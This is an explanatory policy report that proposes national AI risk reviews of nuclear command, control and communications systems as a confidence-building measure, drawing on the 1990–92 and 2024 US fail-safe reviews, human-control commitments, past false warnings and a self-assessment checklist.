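# National Reviews of AI Risk in Nuclear Weapons Systems as a Confidence-Building Measure

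## Nuclear command systems, AI and the idea of reviewing and sharing

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Each needs a way to detect an attack, inform whoever is authorized to order a nuclear strike, and send that order to its forces. The people, procedures and equipment that do this make up a state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system. Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to enter NC3 and the intelligence work around it, bringing risks that governments only partly understand.

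Under one proposal for dealing with those risks, each nuclear-armed state would conduct an AI risk review of its own systems and correct the problems it found. This would require fairly little diplomacy, because no treaty would mandate the review and no foreign inspectors would check it. The state would then share some of how it had done the review and what it had learned with other states. Sharing this information could make the review a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces another state's fear or misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons.

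### From the sensor to the order

The United States has published much about its NC3, so its system is the natural one to trace from end to end. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere then track the missile through the middle of its flight. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from an American think tank, counts more than 250 components in the network, from satellites and undersea cables to flying command posts.

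Interpreting the sensor data then takes both machines and human judgement. The U.S. Department of Defense, in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, divides the work into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Surveillance covers detection and reporting. In correlation, staff combine the sensor data with intelligence about potentially hostile events. In the warning step, they compare automated displays with voice reports from the sensor sites. In assessment, a senior officer judges how likely it is that an attack is in progress. For North America, that officer is the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. The department wants two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, because a fault or lighting effect that causes a false reading in one will probably not affect the other.

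The assessment goes by emergency conference call to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only the president can authorise nuclear use. If the president does so, command centres send an emergency action message to the missile silos, bombers and submarines. If the ground centres have been destroyed, an aircraft can relay the order or launch land-based missiles itself.

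The Department of Defense divides this activity into five functions. Situation monitoring and decision-making are the two just described. Planning prepares options in advance, force direction carries out or halts an order, and force management keeps crews trained and weapons maintained. AI could be used in any of the five, and its dangers differ considerably among them.

The whole sequence has to happen quickly. From 1957 the Soviet Union had a missile that could reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes. Neighbouring states have far less time. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said that, during the fighting of May 2025, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming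 Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su, Wan and colleagues also stress that outsiders know little about most NC3 systems and that these systems vary greatly. In China, the term refers mainly to software for command and control. In India, only a political council can authorise nuclear use, and an executive council advises it.

American planners sum up what they want from NC3 as "always/never". Forces must always be able to carry out a valid presidential order, whatever the enemy has destroyed, and must never launch or detonate a weapon without such an order or by accident. Cortino and Murphy describe these as two outcomes in opposition. Every extra lock or check helps with "never" but could also block a genuine order. Spare communication links and faster procedures help with "always" but create more openings for error or sabotage. An AI tool that speeds up warning affects both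 goals, since it may give a leader more time or deliver a false alarm sooner and in a more convincing form.

### Where AI is in use, and where people only suspect it

Nuclear warning has used automation since at least the late 1950s, when the American SAGE network linked warning radars to interceptor aircraft through one of the first computer networks. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko satellite system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be wrong. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls today's warning systems semi-automated. Software that learns patterns from data, rather than following written rules, is newer. It includes large language models, which can summarise reports and suggest options.

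There is less firm public evidence of such software inside nuclear systems than the amount of commentary suggests. The best-documented uses are in the related fields of intelligence analysis and military planning. According to an interview in War on the Rocks, an American defence outlet, the Pentagon used AI for both in its recent operations in Iran and is concentrating its adoption of AI on these two fields and office work. Those operations were conventional. But the correlation step in missile warning draws on intelligence as well as sensors, so AI that shapes intelligence can influence a nuclear decision even if it is not installed in NC3. The same interview mentions continuing work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity, which is the clearest sign of AI on the communications side.

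Serving nuclear commanders rarely comment on AI, but Sergei Karakaev, who leads Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, did so in December 2024. He said that AI technologies were being introduced to automate some of the force's routine operations, and that nobody had yet fully studied them. Su and colleagues quote his view that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons is "currently impractical", which leaves open doing so in the future.

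*Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy 2023* (2024) sets out how the US National Nuclear Security Administration planned to use AI in the simulation programme that has replaced underground tests since 1992. The agency maintains American warheads and has no part in deciding whether to fire them. A mistake there would be more likely to mislead officials about an ageing weapon than to mislead a president about an attack.

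AI's role in nuclear targeting is less clear. The cruise missiles India used in May 2025 had AI-based guidance and target recognition, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. In late 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States tested AI on sonar data to help track Chinese submarines. Both systems are non-nuclear, but they could threaten another state's nuclear forces or command. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Isabelle Williams, Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026) lists targeting and decision support among the nuclear applications AI is already entering. It does not tie them to particular systems, so the claim is best read as an informed judgement about where nuclear weapons systems are heading.

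Discussion of AI in early warning and decision support is mostly about plans. In *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, published in June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists expected AI's role to grow first in American warning sensors and decision-support tools. Britain's Ministry of Defence told Parliament in 2025 that it was researching the risks of AI in sensitive applications, but did not say whether it was using AI in them.

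Other uses of AI in nuclear weapons systems are suspected but not confirmed. China is building a layered network of warning satellites and radars, and American analysts think the data are combined at joint command posts, which would be an obvious place to use AI. Yet Su and colleagues found nothing directly linking AI to the warning systems that would let a state launch before enemy warheads land. They note that Pakistan has an incentive to speed up its response with AI, but this is not evidence that it has done so. Russia's Poseidon, an alleged nuclear-armed underwater drone that would steer itself, is similarly uncertain.

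AI could also make these systems safer. Faster processing might give leaders more time to think, and better filtering might reject false alarms that a tired crew would believe. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes a chatbot-assisted search that found several hundred works since 2022 with a mainly negative view of the subject. It argues that these worries have some basis but cover only a small part of what analysts should discuss. A review that looked only for reasons to keep AI out would be too narrow in the same way.

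### Unwanted use, safeguards and reviews

A state's nuclear weapons could be used against its wishes, or in a way it would regret, in three ways. Unauthorised use happens without a valid order, as when a crew acts on its own or an intruder forges a command. Accidental use results from a malfunction or mishap. Inadvertent use happens when a leader with full authority deliberately orders a strike because of a mistaken belief, such as one caused by a false warning. If Soviet leaders had believed the Oko report and fired, that would have been inadvertent use.

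Much of the concern about AI involves inadvertent use, and this affects what a review should examine. Locks and codes can stop a rogue crew, but they don't protect against a genuine order from a misinformed president, because every part of the system is then working as intended.

A fail-safe measure is a safeguard designed so that the failure of a part does not lead to nuclear use. A familiar example is the permissive action link, which keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters a prescribed code, so a broken line or a missing code leaves the weapon locked. A fail-safe review is a state's periodic examination of whether its own safeguards, taken together, still protect against all three kinds of unwanted use. The United States has carried out such reviews, and the proposal on AI is modeled on them. A state could make its AI risk review part of a fail-safe review or run it separately.

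A confidence-building measure tries to change what the other side knows or fears, while leaving the arsenal alone. Arms control, by contrast, limits weapons or what states may do with them, often with some way to verify compliance. For example, the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, was a confidence-building measure that gave each leader a quicker way to find out what the other was doing.

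### What states have promised about human control

Governments have so far responded to worries about AI mainly by promising that people will stay in charge. The three most important promises cover different parts of the process from sensor to launch.

France, Britain and the United States (the P3) made the broadest commitment in a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They undertook to maintain human control over the actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". "Informing" plausibly covers early warning and intelligence as well as the order itself. But the three governments did not list the critical actions, and Su and colleagues find that no state has fully listed them since. It is also unclear how much a person must do, since an officer who reads and forwards a machine's summary is, at least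 formally, involved in informing the decision.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment when they met in Lima in November 2024, agreeing on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement included China, which had not joined the P3 paper. It covers only the decision itself, not what comes before or after. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026), by a former State Department official, describes the statement as a response to the "killer robots" worry, the fear that leaders will let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war. Few people propose this. The two presidents also spoke of considering the risks of AI carefully, but did not settle how to do so.

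Congress wrote the third promise into section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for 2025. The text, which the legal database AGORA reproduces as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it national policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It then names three areas of concern: how weapons systems function, how forces validate messages from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The emphasis is on what happens after the president has decided. Congress was more encouraging about AI's use before that point, and listed early warning networks and strategic communications among the places where it could help. Encode, a campaign group that helped to draft the section, interprets it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as ensuring human control over final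 authorisation. That is a strong reading, because section 1638 is a statement of policy with no compliance test, reporting duty or penalty.

An AI error could lead to a nuclear strike without clearly breaching any of the three statements. In a hypothetical crisis, an AI tool merges satellite, radar and intelligence data and wrongly concludes that an adversary is about to launch. An officer does not notice the error and passes the conclusion up. The president, with minutes to decide, orders a strike, and crews carry it out by hand. A human made the decision, as Biden and Xi wished, and humans took positive action to execute it, as Congress wished. Whether anyone broke the P3 promise depends on a definition that the P3 have not given.

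Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan argued in War on the Rocks in 2024 that ruling out a machine takeover of the arsenal does little to reduce the real risk of unintended launch. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* cites a warning from Jack Shanahan, the general who first led the Pentagon's AI centre, that merging data with AI "may create false confidence" among leaders. Williams doubts that anyone can say what meaningful control is once AI has shortened decision times so much that people need AI to keep up.

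The promises also do not cover every nuclear-armed state. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had taken no clear official position on human control of nuclear decisions by October 2025, when Su and colleagues published their survey. Su and colleagues nevertheless see human control as an implicit norm among the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. Pakistan did join France, Britain and the United States in endorsing a 2024 international blueprint on military AI that mentions such control. Some officials from states without nuclear weapons dislike the principle because they fear that praising human control makes a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. Their objections led the United States to leave a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons out of its 2023 declaration on military AI.

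American legislators tried to add detail in 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would regulate AI that selects targets for a nuclear weapon or executes its launch or detonation. Before deployment, the Pentagon would have to test the system realistically, document its failure modes and prepare fallback procedures. An official no lower than an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve it in writing, and Congress would normally get 15 days' notice. The bill would therefore allow such AI under conditions rather than ban it, and the secretary of defense would decide whether AI in early warning counts as a high-consequence use. The bill is not law. Also in June, a Senate committee approved its own rules in the 2027 defence bill. Liang (2026), in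 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that these rules emphasise human judgement while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI and autonomous weapons.

### Why states might act alone, and the chain the proposal depends on

Nuclear rivals usually reassured each other through treaties, but this has become harder. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. AI would be difficult to cover in a successor treaty anyway. Inspectors can count missile silos, but an update can change a model on a classified network overnight, and a rival who saw enough of the model to be reassured might also see how to attack it. Su and colleagues think blanket bans are unlikely because states hope to gain an advantage from AI. They expect much of the practical regulation to happen within each country, and add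 that any future fail-safe review should cover the technical failures of AI models.

In *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), the Arms Control Association looks to cooperative security agreements to turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, it also called for military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. A national review followed by voluntary disclosure is more modest, and a government could begin one without waiting for others to agree.

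The idea is that a state reviews its nuclear weapons systems, finds where AI could contribute to unwanted use, corrects the problems, and discloses something about the process or the lessons. Other states would then come to think a mistaken launch less likely, or learn something that helps them repair their own systems.

Reviewing and correcting can make other countries safer even if they never hear about it. For example, a government might discover that its warning staff trust a faulty tool and retrain them. Confidence-building also requires other governments to hear about the review and be reassured by it, which the reviewing state cannot control. A rival that hears of a careful review might worry less about a false alarm on the other side. It might also dismiss the announcement as propaganda, or learn from it that the other side has put more AI into its warning system than anyone had supposed,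 and hurry to catch up.

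## The two American fail-safe reviews

Fail-safe began as a procedure for bombers. In 1958 the US Air Force planned to launch its alert bombers without committing them to an attack. They would turn back unless they received a specific instruction to continue to their targets, so a bomber whose radio failed would return instead of attacking. In *Guarding the unthinkable*, a European Leadership Network policy brief, Berghofer (2025) cites an Air Force memorandum from that year as one of the first known uses of the term. She argues that such safeguards become unreliable unless a state keeps re-examining them as threats change. She knows of only two comprehensive re-examinations, both American. The first ran from 1990 to 1992 and the second finished in 2024.

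That count depends on what qualifies as comprehensive. American officials had long reported on their own work. *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (Department of Defense and Department of Energy, 1985), an annual report to the president, covered the security and safety of weapons, control over their use, and the reliability of the people who handle them. In *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) advised a House committee on a narrower subject, accidents in which a warhead might scatter plutonium or produce a nuclear yield. In 2014 an outside team visited all the Navy and Air Force nuclear forces in the United States, and three sites in Europe, to advise the Department of Defense (2014) on how to carry out the nuclear mission better.

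It is harder to exclude the committee in the Department of Defense's *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control System Comprehensive Review Advisory Committee* (2008), a public notice of its meetings. The committee's name suggests that it reviewed much of the same material as the command-system part of the 1990–92 review. If so, outsiders have examined American nuclear command more than the two times usually counted.

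### The Kirkpatrick committee, 1990–92

According to Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, urged the George H.W. Bush administration to begin the first review. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney then chartered the Federal Advisory Committee on Nuclear Failsafe and Risk Reduction and chose Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to chair it. Berghofer writes that Congress mandated both reviews, but Cheney's charter suggests that the first was an executive decision that Congress encouraged.

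Only a redacted version of the committee's final report is public. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the American organization that Nunn co-founded and that now campaigns for fail-safe reviews, describes the unclassified parts in its *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). According to the summary, three working groups, on security, technology and risk reduction, assisted the committee, and five study groups contributed work. The study groups dealt with policy and requirements, weapon systems, the command and control system, ways of destroying a weapon remotely, and "positive control devices", which are locks that need a code.

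Cheney asked the committee to judge whether the command system could both prevent unauthorised use and carry out an authorised order quickly and reliably. This is the "always/never" problem, also called "assure/assure-against". He also asked it to look for weaknesses in the system and ways to fix them, and named two possible fixes: coded control devices on nuclear weapons at sea, and devices that could destroy any American nuclear weapon after launch. The committee also had to consider how to reduce the risk of nuclear war from an accident, a misinterpretation, a miscalculation, terrorism, an unexpected technological breakthrough or a deliberate act.

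So the committee's remit extended well beyond locks and switches to inadvertent use. Several of its proposals addressed that danger by helping governments know more about each other. It favoured multilateral crisis communications, agreements to consult after an incident involving nuclear weapons, and arrangements to give timely warning of a launch. It wanted the United States and Russia to share an overview of their command structures and a lexicon of command-and-control terms. It also supported transferring some safety and control technology to other states, case by case.

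These proposals make the 1992 report a precedent for sharing as well as reviewing. But the committee worked in unusually good conditions. It thought the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared, and it worried more about proliferation and a less predictable world. Washington and Moscow were both withdrawing shorter-range nuclear weapons under the presidential initiatives of 1991 and 1992. The report also has a paragraph on possible measures with China, but all of it is still classified.

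Inside the United States, the committee recommended better standards for judging the reliability of nuclear personnel. It also found that oversight of the command system was complex, and asked whether the system could respond to a changing environment. Andreasen, who worked on arms control at the White House in the 1990s, writes that the committee "authorized" more than 50 steps in total, although an advisory committee can only recommend. Most of the findings and recommendations remain secret, so outsiders cannot check his figure or work out what share of the steps the Pentagon took.

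If a leader ordered a strike on a false warning and learned the truth minutes later, a signal to destruct devices on the missiles could destroy them in flight. Few other safeguards could still help after a mistaken but valid order. A recommendation to install the devices could be hard to accept, however, because an enemy who obtained the signal could disarm the United States in the middle of a war. The study group considered fitting them to intercontinental, submarine-launched and cruise missiles, and later to short-range missiles and bombs. It came up with five options, one of them "bi-national". NTI found very little public information on what the committee finally recommended about the devices, or on whether the Pentagon acted on it.

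### Codes for the Trident submarines

The record on the coded control devices is much clearer. By 1990 American bombers and land-based missiles had coded locks, but ballistic missile submarines relied on procedure. A submarine's crew had everything on board that it needed to carry out a launch order, and the main protection against a rogue launch was that many people had to cooperate. The Navy's reason for this arrangement was that a submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio, and a missing code could stop it from carrying out a genuine order.

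The committee's technology group considered cryptographically coded electronic locks for all nuclear weapons at sea. With such a lock, the crew cannot complete a launch until it receives a code from outside the submarine. This would stop a captain and crew who decided to start a war on their own, as well as a crew that misread an incomplete message. In the 1995 film *Crimson Tide*, a submarine's captain and executive officer fight over whether they have a valid order to fire. The film's epilogue describes steps Washington was taking to rule out such a scenario. Andreasen traces those steps to the Kirkpatrick committee.

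The Pentagon handled the next stage. The Nautilus Institute's *1994 Nuclear Posture Review* describes a review by the Defense Department, the Joint Staff and the armed services that covered six topics, including nuclear safety and security. Both that review and the department's 1995 annual statement to Congress include plans for the coded devices. According to secondary sources that NTI consulted, installation finished in 1996 or 1997, four or five years after the committee reported.

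NTI calls this compelling evidence that the Pentagon carried out the recommendation, and the sequence of events supports that judgement. An outside committee studied a specific device, the department adopted it in its own planning, and the Navy installed it. This is the best-documented case of a fail-safe review changing a nuclear weapons system. That documentation was possible because observers could follow the change, which involved buying equipment and refitting a fleet.

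The record contains little else. At least one public statement indicates that the Pentagon clarified some procedures for emergency action messages. At least four of the committee's risk-reduction ideas also appear in a paper that the defense secretary's office issued in November 1991 for a possible dialogue with the Soviet Union. The committee was still at work then, so NTI cannot tell whether the committee influenced the paper, the paper influenced the committee, or both reflected what seemed sensible at the time.

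### Section 1644 and the second review

Nunn also helped bring about the second review, nearly thirty years later. From early 2020 he and former energy secretary Ernest Moniz, who together chair NTI, pressed Washington to repeat the exercise. NTI worked with Congress on the mandate, which became section 1644 of the defence authorisation act for 2022. The act became law on 27 December 2021, according to the government archive govinfo.

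In Section 1644, Congress restated the Kirkpatrick committee's task and justified repeating it by citing new threats that had since arisen in "the cyber, space, and information warfare domains". This statement of fact imposes no duty, but it indicates which changes legislators had in mind.

The secretary of defense must arrange an "independent review of the safety, security, and reliability of covered nuclear systems". Safety and security are mostly about preventing a weapon from going off or falling into the wrong hands, while reliability includes its working when the president wants it to. Congress thus kept both halves of "always/never" in the second review, as Cheney had in the first.

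In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration said the fail-safe review would cover nuclear weapons, NC3, and "integrated tactical warning/attack assessment systems". The last item is early warning, so the reviewers could follow the whole path from a satellite reading to a launch, which matters a good deal for AI.

Congress set the standard for the review's independence mainly by analogy. The secretary had to ensure that reviewers worked "in a manner similar to" the Kirkpatrick committee. That could mean an outside chair, specialist groups, red teams and access to secrets, but the wording lets the secretary decide which similarities count. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, a fact sheet from around the start of the review, interprets the law more strictly, as requiring the secretary to charter an independent federal advisory committee. However, the sentences that create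 the duty, which Andreasen reproduces, mention such a committee only as the model to follow.

This difference affects what the government must disclose. A 1972 law on federal advisory committees required the Pentagon to announce the command-and-control committee's meetings in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and it published a notice there in 2008 even though the subject was highly sensitive. A secretary who gave the same work to a group of contractors with security clearances would leave less for the public to find.

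NTI also wanted scientists and people from private companies to contribute to the review alongside government experts, and it wanted the review to recommend steps the United States could take alone and with other nuclear-armed states. It asked the president to give direction, and Congress to follow the review's progress and support its main results. It is not publicly clear how many of these wishes the Pentagon met.

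The review took longer than the date of the law might suggest. Ten months after the act passed, the administration still wrote that the Pentagon "will commission" it. In September 2024 Andreasen expected results that autumn. NTI later reported that the reviewers had finished in 2024 and had covered all American nuclear systems. Berghofer dates the review to 2022 in one place, but elsewhere says it ended shortly before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

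### What is public about the result

Very little about the second review is public. None of NTI, Andreasen or Berghofer names its chair or members, says how many recommendations it made, or describes any change that followed. NTI offers the redacted 1992 report and the text of section 1644, but no report from the second review. Berghofer wrote in October 2025 that the Trump administration had made no public statement about the review or about plans to act on it.

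Sources differ on whether Congress has been briefed on the findings. NTI states that the review "was concluded in 2024 and briefed to Congress", and repeats this in *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. Berghofer wrote that "it can be assumed" that Congress had not yet received a briefing.

NTI's version is more likely. Its staff worked with Congress on the mandate, so they were well placed to know, and they state the briefing as a fact. Berghofer makes an assumption, apparently based on the new administration's silence. Both could also be right if the briefing took place after October 2025, since NTI's pages include material from 2025 and 2026 and give no date for it. But NTI has an interest in presenting its main achievement as complete. It does not say which committee was briefed or which official gave the briefing, and its wording could describe either a short session for a few staff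 members or a full closed hearing.

The second American review is the most recent example that campaigners can show to Beijing or Islamabad. But if even sympathetic specialists disagree about whether Congress knows the results, foreign governments have little basis for judging whether the review made anyone safer.

### What made the reviewers independent

A military organization that examines its own safeguards has reasons to find them adequate. Its officers designed the procedures, their careers depend on the system's reputation, and they may no longer notice its oddities. The American reviews included several measures to correct for this bias, with mixed success.

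Berghofer describes both groups of reviewers as people from outside the nuclear enterprise who had access to classified information. This was the most basic feature of the reviews, and both conditions are necessary. Someone without a clearance can comment only on what the Pentagon has published, while someone who has spent a career in nuclear operations may share the assumptions that need checking. Berghofer fairly calls the reviewers "semi-independent", because they relied on the Pentagon for documents, site visits and answers, and it could have steered them by choosing what to show them.

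The Kirkpatrick committee also made a point of seeking disagreement. It took briefings from leading authorities outside government, used red teams, whose job is to attack a plan or conclusion, and considered dissent from the study groups' results. The 1990 panel on warhead safety had proposed permanent red teams to challenge weapon designs and operating procedures, with direct access to the secretaries of defense and energy when a safety dispute could not be settled at a lower level. These measures matter because even a group independent of the Pentagon can reach a consensus without testing it enough.

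A legal mandate gives reviewers a different kind of protection. Cheney created the first committee and could presumably have ended it. The second review was required by an act of Congress, so a defense secretary who dropped it would have broken the law. The mandate did less for openness. The second review has led to a disagreement about a briefing, whereas the first, despite its weaker legal footing, eventually produced a public report of some kind.

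The remaining safeguard is to have someone outside the organization under review read the report. Congress received a classified briefing on the first review in the 1990s, according to Berghofer, who thinks legislators wanted outside reviewers for accountability and impartiality. The armed services committees can question officials in private and help decide what the Pentagon may spend, so a secretary who shelves a recommendation may have to explain why. Not every nuclear-armed state has a legislature that could do this, which limits how far others can copy the American model.

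The process was least independent after the reviewers had finished. Nobody outside the Pentagon was responsible for publicly tracking the 1992 recommendations, so in 2026 NTI was still using posture reviews and secondary sources to work out what had happened to them. Andreasen saw the same danger for the second review, and argued that the next president would have to make sure the Pentagon carried out its recommendations and should make fail-safe reviews regular. Thirty years is too long to wait between reviews of hardware, and especially of software.

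### How far either review covered AI

The first review almost certainly did not cover AI in any modern sense. Andreasen calls 1992 the "digital Stone Age", and NTI's account of the unclassified findings does not mention AI. The committee's mandate came closest by listing an "unexpected technological breakthrough" among the possible causes of nuclear war. A state drafting instructions for a new review could borrow that phrase, which is broad enough to include AI, but reviewers would not know from it what to test.

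The answer is less certain for the second review. Congress named cyber, space and information warfare as the new threats, but not AI. NTI's fact sheet gives cyber as its example of a modern technology that brings new risks. Congress wrote section 1644 about a year before chatbots made large language models familiar to most officials. It adopted its policy on AI and nuclear safeguards only in the defence act for 2025, too late to set the review's terms.

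Even so, the quoted terms did not exclude AI. Reviewers judging the reliability of warning and command systems could have examined any software in them, including software that learns from data, and the Pentagon's interest in such software was growing at the time. A classified chapter on AI may well exist. If it does, it seems not to have settled the matter for NTI. In 2026, two years after the review that NTI had helped to create, it called for "a new generation of AI-informed nuclear fail-safe reviews" in every country with nuclear weapons, including the United States.

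## What a review of AI would have to examine

Reviewers would first have to find the AI in a nuclear weapons system. AI is software, often inside a larger product, and some of the software that matters runs on computers that nobody regards as nuclear. The coded locks of the 1990s were easier to find because they were physical devices on a known number of submarines. Once reviewers had listed the AI software, they could ask how each item might fail, what would keep the failure from reaching a leader, and whether the people along the way would notice it.

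### An inventory of AI

Shanahan (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. Many other networks and sensors feed information into them. Shanahan wants leaders to examine conventional weapons, intelligence systems and ordinary information technology as well as NC3. His examples include the image-recognition models in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that helps identify targets, and language models that staff use to analyse a mission. Either could shape an assessment that later reaches the president's advisers, who may not know that AI contributed to it. He thinks leaders should at least require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

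Reviewers could compile the inventory by starting with decision-makers and working backwards. For each kind of report decision-makers receive, reviewers would identify the sources, the software that processed them, and establish what the recipient knew about that software. Procurement records would be a poor substitute because they would not show, for example, that an analyst had used a general-purpose chatbot to condense a long report.

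Public sources leave the American inventory unclear. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Nine months later, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) described AI for nuclear operations as a lower priority at the Pentagon. But at least one project comes close to the warning system. Agahi reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, plans to develop AI that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data to identify threats. Whether that counts as AI in NC3 depends on where the boundary of NC3 is drawn, which is a good reason for a review to trace information instead of relying on labels.

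The inventory should also cover AI that the state does not own. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 32 experts, several of whom worried about attacks on the people who run nuclear forces. An adversary could use data from phones and apps to identify missile crews and send each member messages tailored to deceive, distract or blackmail them. One interviewee imagined a campaign, prepared over years, that would cut a state's ability to retaliate by 10 percent or more when activated. The study did not estimate how likely such attacks are.

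### How a failure could spread

For each item, reviewers would need to describe a failure and identify a barrier to it that does not depend on the same software. The table gives illustrative examples for uses that governments or analysts have discussed.

| Use of AI | Possible failure | Possible barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting missile tracks | Reports a launch that did not happen, or discards a real one | A second type of sensor, with data that the same model has not processed |
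| Summarising intelligence | Omits a doubt or invents a fact | A label on AI-written text, and access to the original reports |
| Finding conventional targets | Proposes a strike on a site that also serves nuclear forces | A human check against a list of such sites |
| Defending NC3 networks | Blocks a genuine message or misses an intruder | A separate communication link |
| Suggesting options to leaders | Favours escalation when time is short | Options that staff prepared without AI |

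Shanahan is most concerned about errors that pass from one system to another. If one model misreads an image and a second uses the result to judge an adversary's intentions, a small mistake can become a serious warning. Several models working together may also behave in ways that nobody saw when testing them separately. This makes it important to consider common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent safeguards fail for the same reason. Two warning tools from different companies may look independent even though their developers trained them on the same simulated attacks.

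Conventional war already provides cases to study. In the 2026 war against Iran, where American forces used AI to identify targets, a strike on 28 February hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi treats the strike as a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without properly verifying the underlying intelligence. A review could use such cases to distinguish software errors from errors in the information people gave the software.

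### The false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Nuclear warning systems produced false alarms long before modern AI. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data simulating an attack had entered the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and ended the alarm within minutes. NORAD later built a separate test facility so that staff would not have to run tests on the operational computers.

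On 3 June 1980, American command posts again received warnings of an attack, but the number of missiles kept changing and differed from one post to another. Bomber crews started their engines. The sensors had again detected nothing. After the alarm returned three days later, engineers traced it to a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar. NORAD had been testing its communication lines with messages that looked like attack warnings but gave the number of missiles as zero, and the chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. Engineers changed the test messages and added checks for transmission errors.

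In September 1983, the Soviet Oko system mistook sunlight reflecting off high clouds for one launch and then four more. Petrov, the officer who rejected the report, thought a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the system was new. Soviet programmers later had to rewrite the software meant to filter out such reflections.

The faults in these three cases lay in the data, the hardware and the designers' assumptions about nature. Each time, the people on duty had some reason for doubt that did not come from the faulty part. AI could remove such reasons. If a single model had merged the satellite and radar data before the officers saw them in 1979, the officers might have had no separate reading to check. A model that produces one coherent picture might also hide the oddities, such as changing missile counts, that made people suspicious. The three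 cases are reassuring about the officers, but they are too few to show how often people would catch such an error.

### A ready-made list of questions

Reviewers could take some of their questions from the checklist in the European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, which a state can work through without negotiating with anyone. Bianco and Paul (2024) explain in *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction* how the framework works. They developed it through expert workshops and published it in July 2024. It covers AI, autonomous weapons and drones, anti-satellite weapons, deepfakes, offensive cyber operations and quantum technologies over the next five to ten years.

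The framework pairs recommendations, or "guardrails", with open-ended questions. A guardrail may call for an assessment, training, a best practice or a public pledge. Bianco and Paul intended the guardrails for discussion with the P3, and the questions for states that would rather audit themselves than accept outside recommendations. China or Pakistan could use the questions without endorsing any of the recommendations.

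The risks fall into three levels. Technology-inherent risks come from the design and limits of the technology. Operational risks come from the conditions in which people use it. Strategic risks threaten stability or the balance of power between states. A fault can cause problems at all three levels, as when a bad sensor reading misleads an officer, whose report then alarms a government. The table lists the checklist's 14 headings, with one shortened question from each.

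| Level | Risk | What could go wrong | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-inherent | Malfunction | A tool gives a wrong answer, perhaps with high confidence | How do testers validate its accuracy? |
| | Cyber-attacks | Intruders steal data, feed in false data or shut a system down | How do fail-safe reviews simulate such attacks? |
| | Computing constraints | Drones or satellites lack the computing power they need | What criteria apply to memory, bandwidth and delay? |
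| Operational | Automation bias and trust gaps | Staff trust output blindly, or reject it because they cannot check it | How systematically does the state look for either problem? |
| | Information uncertainty and difficulty of attribution | Staff cannot tell real data from fakes, or who made the fakes | How well can investigators trace a deception? |
| | Overreliance | Staff lose the skills they need when a system stops | Are there measurable signs of overreliance? |
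| | Lack of training | Operators misread output or miss signs of hacking | What realistic scenarios do exercises include? |
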